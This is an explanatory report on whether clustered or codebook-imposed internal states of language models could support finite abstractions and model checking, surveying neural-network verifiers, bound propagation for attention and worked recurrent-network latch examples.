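# Could near-discrete internal states make formal verification of language models tractable?

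## What would it mean to verify a language model, and what is a near-discrete state?

Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a system meets an exactly stated requirement on every input it may receive. Chip makers rely on it, as do developers of a few critical pieces of software. It has had little success with large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, which take in text and compute what text is likely to come next. This is partly because a neural network works with long vectors of numbers, any of which can change very slightly, whereas a digital circuit steps between separate states that an engineer can list. Some researchers have found signs that the vectors inside language models nonetheless fall into stable regions, and a designer can also force a model to use a fixed list of vectors. If a checker could work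 with a limited set of such states instead of the raw numbers, methods that already succeed on circuits might also work on language models.

### Proof, testing and specifications

The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the system on many inputs and looking for failures. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none, a point Donaldson (2026) repeats in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for neural networks in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, but they accept statistical guarantees, which bound the error, where a full mathematical proof is infeasible.

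Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to randomised testing because proof did not scale. For example, the seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof runs to around 165,000 lines. When the seL4 team added one feature, redoing the proof took about a person-year. Language models have since greatly reduced this labour. Donaldson reports that they improved sharply at writing formal proofs in late 2025, and because a conventional program checks each proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This helps when there is an argument to write down. The people who wrote seL4 had reasons for thinking that each part would work, and the proof sets out those reasons in full, but training produces a neural network's weights without any such reasons.

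A proof also needs something to prove. A specification is the exactly stated property together with the set of inputs it covers. One basic kind is the safety property, which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, gloss as "nothing bad happens": for instance, two processes never enter their critical sections at the same time. For neural networks the standard example is robustness. Take an image x₀ and prove that every image within a small distance ε of it gets the same label:

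for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, label(x) = label(x₀).

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Robustness avoids this problem because it requires only that the label stay the same, whether or not it is correct.

A verifier is a program that takes a system and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "true" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "true" or "false". Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but not complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a method that searches for a counterexample for a while and returns "true"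 if it finds none. This method is complete but unsound, and is effectively testing.

Many practical tools for neural networks compute ranges that are certain to contain the network's true outputs. If the whole range satisfies the property, so does the network. If the range is too loose, the tool cannot prove the property, even though it may hold. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls this a "don't know" state. Although such results cause delays, for safety it is more important that a tool be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, because that error could put a dangerous system into use.

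### Why a finite system can be searched

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols. For example, a parity automaton tracks whether the string of 0s and 1s it has read so far contains an even or odd number of 1s. It has two states, *even* and *odd*, and starts in *even*. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it.

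Suppose the specification is that adding two 1s to the end of any string leaves the machine in the state it was in before. There are infinitely many strings, but they can lead to only two states. From *even*, two 1s lead to *odd* and back to *even*. From *odd*, they lead to *even* and back to *odd*. Those two checks prove the property for strings of every length. Testing every string of up to 20 symbols would take about two million runs and would not guarantee the result for a string of 21.

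Model checking automates this sort of reasoning. The checker starts from the initial state, adds every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable in one step from those, and so on until a round adds nothing new. If there are finitely many states, the search must eventually stop. If it finds a bad state, the path to that state is a counterexample that an engineer can replay. Otherwise, the bad state is unreachable and the property holds. For one widely used specification logic, Clarke and colleagues give a running time roughly proportional to the size of the state graph multiplied by the length of the formula.

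The problem is that the graph can grow exponentially with the size of the system. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states between them. This growth is called state explosion. In 2009 Clarke and colleagues thought that plain enumeration might be enough for systems with about a million states. Compact encodings of large sets of states can handle far more states for some designs, but Donaldson warns that the size of these encodings may vary widely with something as minor as the order in which an engineer lists the variables.

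Another remedy is abstraction, which replaces the system with a smaller one that leaves out detail. Clarke, in a retrospective also titled *Model Checking*, describes model checking as a technique for systems that are finite-state "or that have finite-state abstractions". A neural network would have to be of the second kind. A finite abstraction of a network is a finite-state model whose possible behaviours include all those of the network. Any safety property that holds of the abstraction therefore holds of the network too. The abstraction may also include behaviours that the network never shows, so the checker can raise a false alarm.

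### Recurrent networks and transformers

The neural network most like an automaton is the recurrent kind. It keeps one vector h, its state, and updates it once per symbol:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is a vector that encodes the symbol at step t and F is a function fixed by training. A further function computes the output from hₜ. Bollig notes that one can view this as an automaton with infinitely many states, since h can be any vector of real numbers.

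Suppose such a network is trained on parity and its state is a single number, which is close to 0 after an even count of 1s and close to 1 after an odd count. For practical purposes the network would have two states, and the two checks above would nearly suffice. They would not fully suffice because small deviations might build up over a long string until the number drifted from one state to the other.

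Today's large language models are generally transformers, which work differently. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token, together with its position, into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part.

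Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. From the vector at position i the layer computes a query q, and from the vector at every position j up to and including i it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It then forms a weighted average of the values,

Σ pⱼvⱼ, with pⱼ proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the key vectors, so that positions whose keys match the query count most. A linear map turns the result back into a vector of the right size, and the layer adds it to the stream. The feedforward part is a small network that processes each position separately and adds its own result. (Most transformers also rescale the vectors along the way.) The vector that a network computes at one layer and one position is an activation.

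After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a complete response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

This design makes it harder to find an automaton inside a transformer. A recurrent network carries forward a single vector, while a transformer carries forward the vectors at all earlier positions, so the collection grows with every token. If each position could be in any of 100 states, a text of 1,000 tokens could put the model into any of 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A finite model of a transformer therefore needs either a limit on the text's length or some reason why most of those vectors do not matter. There is little earlier research to build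 on. Bollig's lecture notes mention only a few works that verify transformers, and those concern robustness.

### Three meanings of "discrete"

Every language model is already finite in a trivial sense. A computer stores each number in a limited number of bits, 32 in the common single-precision format, so an activation can take only finitely many values. That alone doesn't make verification tractable. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, an activation consists of 896 numbers. At 32 bits each, the number of possible bit patterns for one activation has more than 8,600 digits.

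The bits do matter because floating-point arithmetic rounds its results. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, and a different order of operations can give a different answer. A network on real hardware therefore computes a slightly different function from the one its equations describe, and a proof about the idealised network may not hold for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

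A more useful possibility is that a trained model occupies only a small part of this enormous space, because training has bunched its activations together. A near-discrete state is a cluster of activations, separated from other clusters, whose members the rest of the network treats almost alike. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested something close to the last part of that definition. They took the activations that two prompts produce after the first layer, moved in small steps along the straight line from one to the other, and measured how far the model's final activation shifted. For dissimilar prompts it hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. They infer that the space contains "stable regions" with sharp borders. They did not count the regions, so the activations that real text produces could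 fall in a vast number of them. A stable region also need not be a cluster, because the activations within it could be spread out.

Language models seem to work more like automata on tasks that only require keeping track of a state. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues studied transformers that write out intermediate steps and found sets of neurons that identify each state with nearly 100% accuracy.

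But a discrete task does not guarantee discrete activations. Abdullah X (2026) trained tiny transformers on hidden Markov models, which are discrete random processes that move between a few hidden states and emit symbols. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on how probable each hidden state is given the symbols so far, and those probabilities can take many values between 0 and 1. The trained networks predicted almost as well as the theoretical optimum, and their activations carried partial information about these probabilities. Rounding the activations to a few states would lose some of that information.

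A designer can also impose discreteness, usually with a codebook, a learned list of vectors from which the network must choose a few to represent each activation. The discrete states are then built in, so there is no need to search for clusters afterwards. A long codebook with several choices at every position can still produce a huge number of combinations.

### The proposal

The idea under examination is to build a finite abstraction of a language model out of near-discrete states, whether training happens to produce them or a designer forces them, and to run a model checker on the result. It depends on a chain of four claims:

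1. Near-discrete states exist in language models, or designers can create them.
2. They are few enough for a checker to handle.
3. For every allowed input, one can prove which states may follow which.
4. One can express the property of interest in terms of those states.

If a model's internal states are grouped into a few coarse clusters, the states within each cluster are likely to differ in ways that affect later layers. Finer clusters behave more uniformly, but there are more of them. Twenty independent yes-or-no distinctions make about a million combinations, which is the size that Clarke and colleagues gave for plain enumeration.

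Claims about transitions between clusters can end up relying on tests without anyone noticing. A researcher can run a model on a million texts, record which cluster follows which, and draw the result as an automaton, but that diagram only summarises a million tests. A finite abstraction must contain every transition that any allowed input could cause, so somebody has to prove a statement about each cluster as a whole, including points in it that no text has yet produced. This again requires proving something about a continuous network, which is hard. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge for verifiers. The hope is that many small proofs, each about one tight cluster and one step of computation, are easier than a single proof about the whole model.

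Some requirements fit the scheme well. To show that a model never prints a certain string, it would be enough to know which tokens each state allows and which states can follow it. Harmfulness is harder because it has no complete formal specification, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *BEAVER*. Their method bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a stated check. For harmfulness, they use stand-ins such as a string match, a program that scans code for security flaws, or a trained classifier, and their guarantees are relative to the stand-in. A checker that works on internal states would also need to link the clusters to whatever the stand-in detects.

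Translating a plain-language requirement into a formal one is also error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A sound checker given an incorrect translation could return a valid proof of the wrong property.

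## How far do verifiers get with continuous networks?

Researchers have spent about a decade building programs that prove properties of continuous networks, and even a finite model of a language model would depend on such proofs. These programs work well on small networks and small sets of inputs. Very small examples are enough to show why language models are hard to verify this way.

### Exact methods

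Most verifiers started with networks built on the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(z, 0). Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs y = relu(z). Bollig shows how to write such a network as a logical formula. Every neuron contributes the equation for its weighted sum and a choice between two cases:

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

The verifier joins the formulas for all the neurons and adds the negation of the specification. Any assignment of real numbers that satisfies the combined formula includes an input that violates the specification. If no such assignment exists, the specification holds. When the specification is also linear, an algorithm can in principle always determine whether such an assignment exists, so the method is sound and complete.

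The programs that search for such an assignment are SMT solvers ("satisfiability modulo theories"), which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Mixed-integer programming does the same job with an optimiser. It replaces the "or" with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the neuron becomes four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0.

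Once a solver has fixed every neuron as on or off, only linear constraints remain, which are easy to solve. But n neurons have 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Reluplex, an SMT solver from 2017, adapts a standard algorithm for linear constraints and delays each on/off choice as long as possible. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits the Reluplex paper with proving that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, into a question about a network. Every known complete method therefore takes exponential time in the worst case.

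Version 2.0 of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, turns part of the search into continuous optimisation by minimising the total amount by which a candidate solution violates the ReLU equations. This can speed up the search but does not improve the worst case. According to *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), exact methods cannot yet handle transformers the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

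### Bounds in place of exact values

Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. It starts from the input ranges, computes ranges certain to contain every value in the first layer, uses those to bound the second layer, and so on. The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron.

Take the tiny network

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

which computes the absolute value of x. By interval arithmetic, relu(x) lies in [0, 1] and so does relu(−x), so their sum lies in [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1]. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but nothing in the two intervals records that they come from the same x. Asked to prove that y ≤ 1.5, a verifier using intervals would return "unknown", although the property is true.

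DeepPoly and CROWN keep that connection by placing each neuron between two straight lines instead of two constants. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat the two analyses as equivalent. For z between l < 0 and u > 0, the lines are

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for relu(x) and (1 − x)/2 for relu(−x). When the verifier adds them, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. With the same α for both neurons the lower lines cancel too, which gives y ≥ 0, so the verifier obtains the exact range. In a deeper network it works backwards from the output, substituting one layer's lines into the next, until it has a bound that is linear in the original input.

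The best α depends on the property. For example, relu(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its minimum on [−1, 1] is 0. With α = 0 or α = 1, the verifier can prove only that the expression is at least −1/2, but with α = 1/2 it can prove the exact minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient descent. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so if the optimiser gets stuck, the bound may be looser but is still valid.

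Straight lines still leave a gap. At x = 0, the upper line for relu(x) is at 1/2, while the function is 0. Gaps like this widen the input ranges for the next layer, which makes that layer's lines looser.

### Splitting into cases

Even plain intervals give the right answer in the first example if the verifier splits the input at zero. For x in [0, 1], relu(−x) is exactly 0, and for x in [−1, 0], relu(x) is exactly 0. These two cases cover every input, and y lies in [0, 1] in both.

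Branch-and-bound automates this. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks an undecided neuron, one whose range includes both positive and negative values of z. It splits the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z < 0, and the neuron is exactly linear in each. It then recomputes the bounds, drops every case in which they prove the property, and splits the rest. With n undecided neurons it may need 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

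Good bounds reduce this number by fixing more neurons in advance and closing whole branches early. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, includes the conditions from each split in its bound calculation, so it does not need to solve a separate linear program for every subproblem. A graphics processor (GPU) can then work on thousands of subproblems in parallel.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition compares these tools on common problems and equal-cost hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. α,β-CROWN came first. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool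 that looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, came ninth.

The networks vary enormously in size, as this selection shows:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acas XU | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ViT | image classification with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
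| cifar100 | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

The benchmarks include VGGNet16, which has more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2, so parameter count alone does not put a network out of range, though the tools may not solve every problem about a network that is included. The number of neurons that stay undecided over the chosen inputs and the kind of arithmetic the network performs matter more than parameter count. One image-generation benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but only five of their inputs vary. No benchmark involves a model that generates text.

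### What attention adds

In a ReLU network, each weighted sum multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. To bound such a product with linear expressions, suppose that q is at least a and k is at least c. Then (q − a)(k − c) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

qk ≥ cq + ak − ac.

The upper ends of the two ranges give another lower bound in the same way. If q and k both range over [−1, 1], the two lower bounds are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1. At q = k = 0 both equal −1, while the true product is 0.

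For planes of this kind, Huang and colleagues calculate that the average error is the product of the two ranges' half-widths. If both ranges become ten times narrower, the average error becomes a hundred times smaller. This favours proofs about tight clusters of activations over proofs that cover a wide region at once. The errors also add up, because an attention score sums the products of matching query and key entries.

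Softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights, involves exponentials and a division. It also makes the weights sum to 1, a constraint that is lost when each weight is bounded by a separate interval. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The intervals alone allow the first and second weights to both be 0.5. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3 and the first is always larger.

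Normalization, the rescaling step in most transformers, also makes verification harder because it divides each entry of a vector by a quantity that depends on all the others. However, it limits how large the entries can get. In a vector of d entries with mean 0 and mean square 1, no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size, however loose the earlier bounds were. For the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, that limit is about 28. A typical entry is around 1, so the limit stops the bounds from growing indefinitely but does not make them tight.

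Depth adds to the difficulty. Huang and colleagues observe that changing a single word perturbs every position from the second layer onwards, because attention mixes the positions. After that, all the products, softmaxes and normalizations work on uncertain numbers, and each layer starts with the excess width that has built up in the bounds from earlier layers.

### Tighter bounds and more memory

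Two groups improved the bounds on attention in 2026. Huang and colleagues start from the pair of planes for each product and interpolate between them, using gradient descent to choose the mixture that best helps the property at hand. (They also tried planes tangent to a curved bound, which did less well overall.) Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, take the smaller of the two upper planes, U₁ and U₂, and rewrite it as

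min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − relu(U₁ − U₂).

They can then apply the existing methods for bounding a ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(U₁ − U₂) gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, which is again a mixture of the two planes. The two groups derived the same family of bounds in different ways.

Both tested small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They let the vector for one word move within a distance ε and searched for the largest ε at which they could prove that the label stays the same. Huang and colleagues used models of one to three layers. On Yelp reviews, with ordinary Euclidean distance, the older method certified an average ε of 0.307 for one layer, 0.211 for two and 0.130 for three. Interpolation raised these to 0.323, 0.221 and 0.142. The decline with depth may partly reflect deeper models being less robust, but looser bounds would produce the same pattern. For three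 layers, one check took up to 100 seconds with interpolation, against 21 with the older method.

Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, for 1,400 tasks in all. At six layers, their optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times the baseline's. This figure is a maximum at twice the depth, so it is not directly comparable with the averages above. On one of the two datasets, their version took an average of 974 seconds to find the largest radius for a six-layer model, compared with 11 for the baseline. Their standard models also omit the division by the standard deviation in normalization, which removes one difficulty of verifying a deployed language model.

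Memory is a separate limit, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to relieve by splitting the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds across two GPUs. This cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with one very wide hidden layer. In deeper networks, however, the scheme has to fall back on interval arithmetic for some of the middle layers. The output bounds moved by about 2.5 to 5.6 on four-layer networks and by more than 700 on a six-layer one. The bounds stayed sound, but interval errors can compound so fast that the six-layer bounds would be too wide for most purposes.

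Their other scheme splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer just before using it. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Branch-and-bound eliminated this reduction because the weights no longer took up most of the memory. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. A vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte per GPU for ten rounds of branch-and-bound. The ratio of memory to weights depends on how many subproblems the tool handles at once, but a verifier for a model with gigabytes of weights would need to store far less per neuron.

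### Certified findings about attention heads

Zhang and colleagues used set propagation to study the inside of a language model instead of its output. Interpretability researchers often inspect an attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer) on individual inputs to work out what it does. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the same pattern holds for every input in a small neighbourhood. They describe the possible activations as polynomials in shared variables that range from −1 to 1. The product of two polynomials is also a polynomial, so multiplying queries by keys need not introduce any error. They add the requirement that attention weights sum to 1 as an extra constraint.

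Zhang and colleagues applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Earlier research had identified both as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to a previous copy of the current word. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, one head behaved as expected every time and the other 36 times. They then let every entry of the input vectors vary by up to 0.0005. They could certify that the first head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the second head on only one. At 0.002, they could certify neither head on any prompt.

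A head may be stable even if the method fails to certify it, so they also searched the neighbourhood for inputs that changed the head's target. The method was close to exact in the first layer, where they certified 70.2% of cases and the search showed that at most 72.7% could be stable. The gap was much larger in the second layer, where they certified 47.9% and at most 78.1% could be stable. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the figures were 41.1% and 90.9% for a smaller neighbourhood, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

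The results beyond the first layer are also weaker than proofs. To get through several layers, the method replaces them with a linear approximation and allows for the error. That error has a guaranteed limit, but the experiments used a tighter estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 trials. Sampling could still miss the point where the error is largest, so the deeper results are better read as demanding tests.

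The same applies to their result for the whole model. They certified that GPT-2 small's top next token kept its lead over the 19 runners-up on 45 of 50 prompts. When they included the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the number fell to 20.

### A ball around a word is not a set of sentences

All these experiments on text describe the allowed inputs as a ball around the vectors representing a sentence's words. The approach comes from image classification, where a slightly altered image is still a valid input. But a language model receives vectors only from its fixed embedding table, so nearly every point in the ball corresponds to no word.

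Zhang and colleagues calculate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest change of token. A ball of that radius therefore contains no real text except the original sentence, which could be checked by running the model once. The certificate gives some information about how sensitive the network is, but it covers no other sentence.

A larger ball has different problems. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors, so a ball wide enough to include a word's synonyms may also include its opposite, which should change the label. No ball of this kind can cover a sentence with an extra word either, because the number of positions is fixed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the practical meaning of their definition for text. They point to methods that choose a list of acceptable words and draw a box around those words'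 vectors.

Such a box can be useful. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable versions, a single proof over the box would cover all of the roughly 95 trillion possible sentences. The proof would also have to cover every point in between, so it might fail because of a vector that no text can produce. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar idea, using sets that enclose five paraphrases of a sentence. These sets were up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual ball, and with them the researchers found differences between two attention heads that they had missed with the ball. Five ordinary runs would have been enough, though, to check the five paraphrases alone.

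The mismatch arises because text is discrete and the specification is not. A finite abstraction could take tokens as its inputs directly.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Rounding, such as the rounding that turns 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ into 0, can also make a property proved for real numbers fail on a computer. For x between 0.5 and 1, a verifier can prove that (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is at least 0.5, but a computer working in single precision returns 0 for every such x.

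The verifier's own calculations have the same weakness. LeCates and Wu state that their tool, like other leading ones, computes its bounds in floating point, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding. A tool can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this makes it slower and its bounds looser. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in the 2026 competition, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

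Rounding had caused trouble in the competition itself. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another won points for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If that output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the verdict on an input very close to a boundary can still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

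Small rounding errors are much less likely to invalidate a proof with a wide margin. But rounding errors can be large, and Szász and colleagues built networks designed to exploit them.

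## When can clusters of activations carry a proof?

A cluster shows only where activations tend to lie. To use clusters in a proof, the verifier has to draw an exact boundary around each one, which turns it into a cell, and then show where the network sends every point inside. For a recurrent network with a single neuron, this takes six short calculations, and the result holds for inputs of any length. The method gets harder when a state consists of hundreds of numbers.

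### Turning cells into states

The standard construction comes from hardware verification. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) assign every state of a system to one abstract state. For a network, this means assigning every activation to one cell. The finite model has one state per cell and can start in any cell that contains a possible starting activation of the network. It can move from cell A to cell B on an input symbol if reading that symbol takes the network from at least one activation in A to an activation in B. A cell counts as safe only if every activation in it is safe.

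Every run of the network traces a path through the model. The run starts at a point in some cell, and the model can start in that cell. Each symbol then moves the network to a point in the same cell or another, and the model has a transition for every such move. So if no path through the model reaches an unsafe cell, no run reaches an unsafe activation, however long the input is.

The argument requires every activation that the network can reach to lie in some cell. Covering the whole activation space with cells would ensure this, but a closed set of cells is often enough. A set is closed if every allowed input maps every point in its cells to a point in one of its cells. If the network's activations start inside a closed set, they stay there, so the proof doesn't need to cover anything outside it.

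Extra transitions don't make a proof unsound, so a verifier that can compute only a loose range for where a cell goes can record a transition to every cell the range touches. However, the extra transitions can cause false alarms. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into a single state, "go", that state gets a transition to itself, because green leads to yellow. The model can then stay in "go" forever, although the real light always returns to red.

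### A network with two provable states

Consider a recurrent network whose state is one number h:

h′ = tanh(3h + 6x), with x equal to −1, 0 or 1.

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. When x is 0, the weight 3 keeps a large positive h positive and a large negative h negative. When x is 1 or −1, the weight 6 overrides the old value of h. The network therefore works as a latch, which means it stores the last nonzero symbol.

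Take an upper cell [0.9, 1] and a lower cell [−1, −0.9]. Because tanh always increases, the verifier only has to compute the two ends of each range:

| Symbol | From the upper cell | From the lower cell |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.991 to 0.995 (upper) | −0.995 to −0.991 (lower) |
| x = 1 | above 0.9999 (upper) | 0.995 to 0.997 (upper) |
| x = −1 | −0.997 to −0.995 (lower) | below −0.9999 (lower) |

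Every range fits inside one of the two cells, so the cells are closed and the network behaves as a two-state automaton. The automaton stays in its current state on 0, goes to the upper state on 1 and goes to the lower state on −1. So h is at least 0.9 whenever the last nonzero symbol was 1, however many 0s have followed. The proof assumes that the network starts in one of the cells. If it starts at h = 0 and reads only 0s, it stays at 0, which is in neither cell.

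*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online textbook on recurrent networks, states the general condition. Each automaton state q has its own non-overlapping region of activation space. If the automaton goes from q to q′ on some symbol, the network must send the whole region of q into the region of q′ on that symbol. This condition is stronger than correct behaviour on real inputs because it also covers points that no input reaches. Finite strings over a finite alphabet can take the network to only countably many points, whereas a region with any width contains uncountably many.

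Without a closed set of cells, a verifier can still follow the range of possible states one step at a time. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this for recurrent networks up to a chosen number of steps. Exact bounds on a layer of n neurons would require solving 2n optimisation problems at each step, which soon becomes intractable, so the implementation uses CROWN bounds for the layer, which take less computation. The guarantee ends at the last step computed, whereas the latch proof holds for any number of steps because each step it covers ends in a cell from which it also covers the next.

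### What one sampled point misses

Suppose a researcher divides the latch's range differently, into [−0.1, 1] and [−1, −0.1), and tests one point in each cell. The symbol 0 takes 0.95 to 0.993 and −0.95 to −0.993, so both points stay in their cells. The researcher then draws an automaton in which 0 never changes the state, and a model checker "proves" that no run of 0s can take the network from the first cell to the second.

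This is false. From −0.05, which is in the first cell, successive 0s give −0.149, −0.419, −0.850 and −0.988, so the first 0 moves the network into the second cell. Adding samples might not reveal the mistake, since a million points between 0 and 1 would all be consistent with the wrong automaton. The correct model of these cells has two transitions on 0 from the first cell, one back to itself and one to the second.

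Kolen made a similar criticism of researchers who extracted automata from trained networks. *Fool's Gold* describes two conditions that can produce illusory automata: the network's later states depend sensitively on its starting point, and the observer measures those states only coarsely.

### How much error a cell can absorb

If the weight 3 in the latch is replaced by 0.9, the check for x = 0 fails because the upper cell maps to the range from tanh(0.81), about 0.67, to tanh(0.9), about 0.72, which is well outside the cell. Each further input of 0 brings h closer to 0, and after 100 of them h is below 0.00003.

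All six checks would still pass with two different cells, an upper one containing every h above 0 and a lower one containing every h below 0. Reading a 0 leaves the sign of h unchanged, and the other two symbols still set it correctly. In exact arithmetic, this network also stores the last nonzero symbol however many 0s follow. But no gap separates the two cells, so after a long run of 0s a tiny error could change the sign.

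A general condition follows from asking how far a point can end up from the centre of the next cell. Let a cell have centre c and radius r, and let the next cell have centre c′ and the same radius. Three quantities matter:

- λ is the contraction factor: the network maps any point of the cell at distance s from c to a point at most λs from where it maps c.
- δ is the distance between c′ and the point to which the network maps c.
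- e is the largest error that rounding or noise can add in one step.

The distance from the new point to c′ is at most the sum of the three contributions. The point therefore lands in the next cell if

λr + δ + e ≤ r.

For λ below 1, this is the same as r ≥ (δ + e)/(1 − λ). The cells must also not overlap, so their centres must be more than 2r apart. That distance must exceed 4(δ + e) if λ is 0.5, and 20(δ + e) if λ is 0.9.

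On the symbol 0, the original latch maps the centre of the upper cell, 0.95, to 0.993, so δ is 0.043. Its λ is about 0.05 and r is 0.05, so λr + δ is 0.046, just below r. With the weight 0.9, points in the cell still move closer together, with λ about 0.5. But the centre moves to 0.69, so δ is 0.26, which is already more than r, and no error would be tolerable. The network must therefore send each cluster to the right place as well as contract it.

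Wider cells allow more error. With cells [0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, −0.5], the original latch has λ ≈ 0.54 and δ ≈ 0.005. The condition then guarantees that the latch tolerates an error of 0.22 at every step, but computing the ends of each range directly shows that it tolerates 0.4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that the weakest contraction applies throughout the cell and that all the errors point the same way.

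In the opposite direction, Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a recurrent network which reliably imitates a finite automaton, even when bounded noise disturbs its state, must have separate regions for the automaton's states. Each region has some width and includes its boundary, which rules out the two cells that meet at 0, since neither includes that point. These regions must exist, but they may have complicated shapes that a clustering program would not find.

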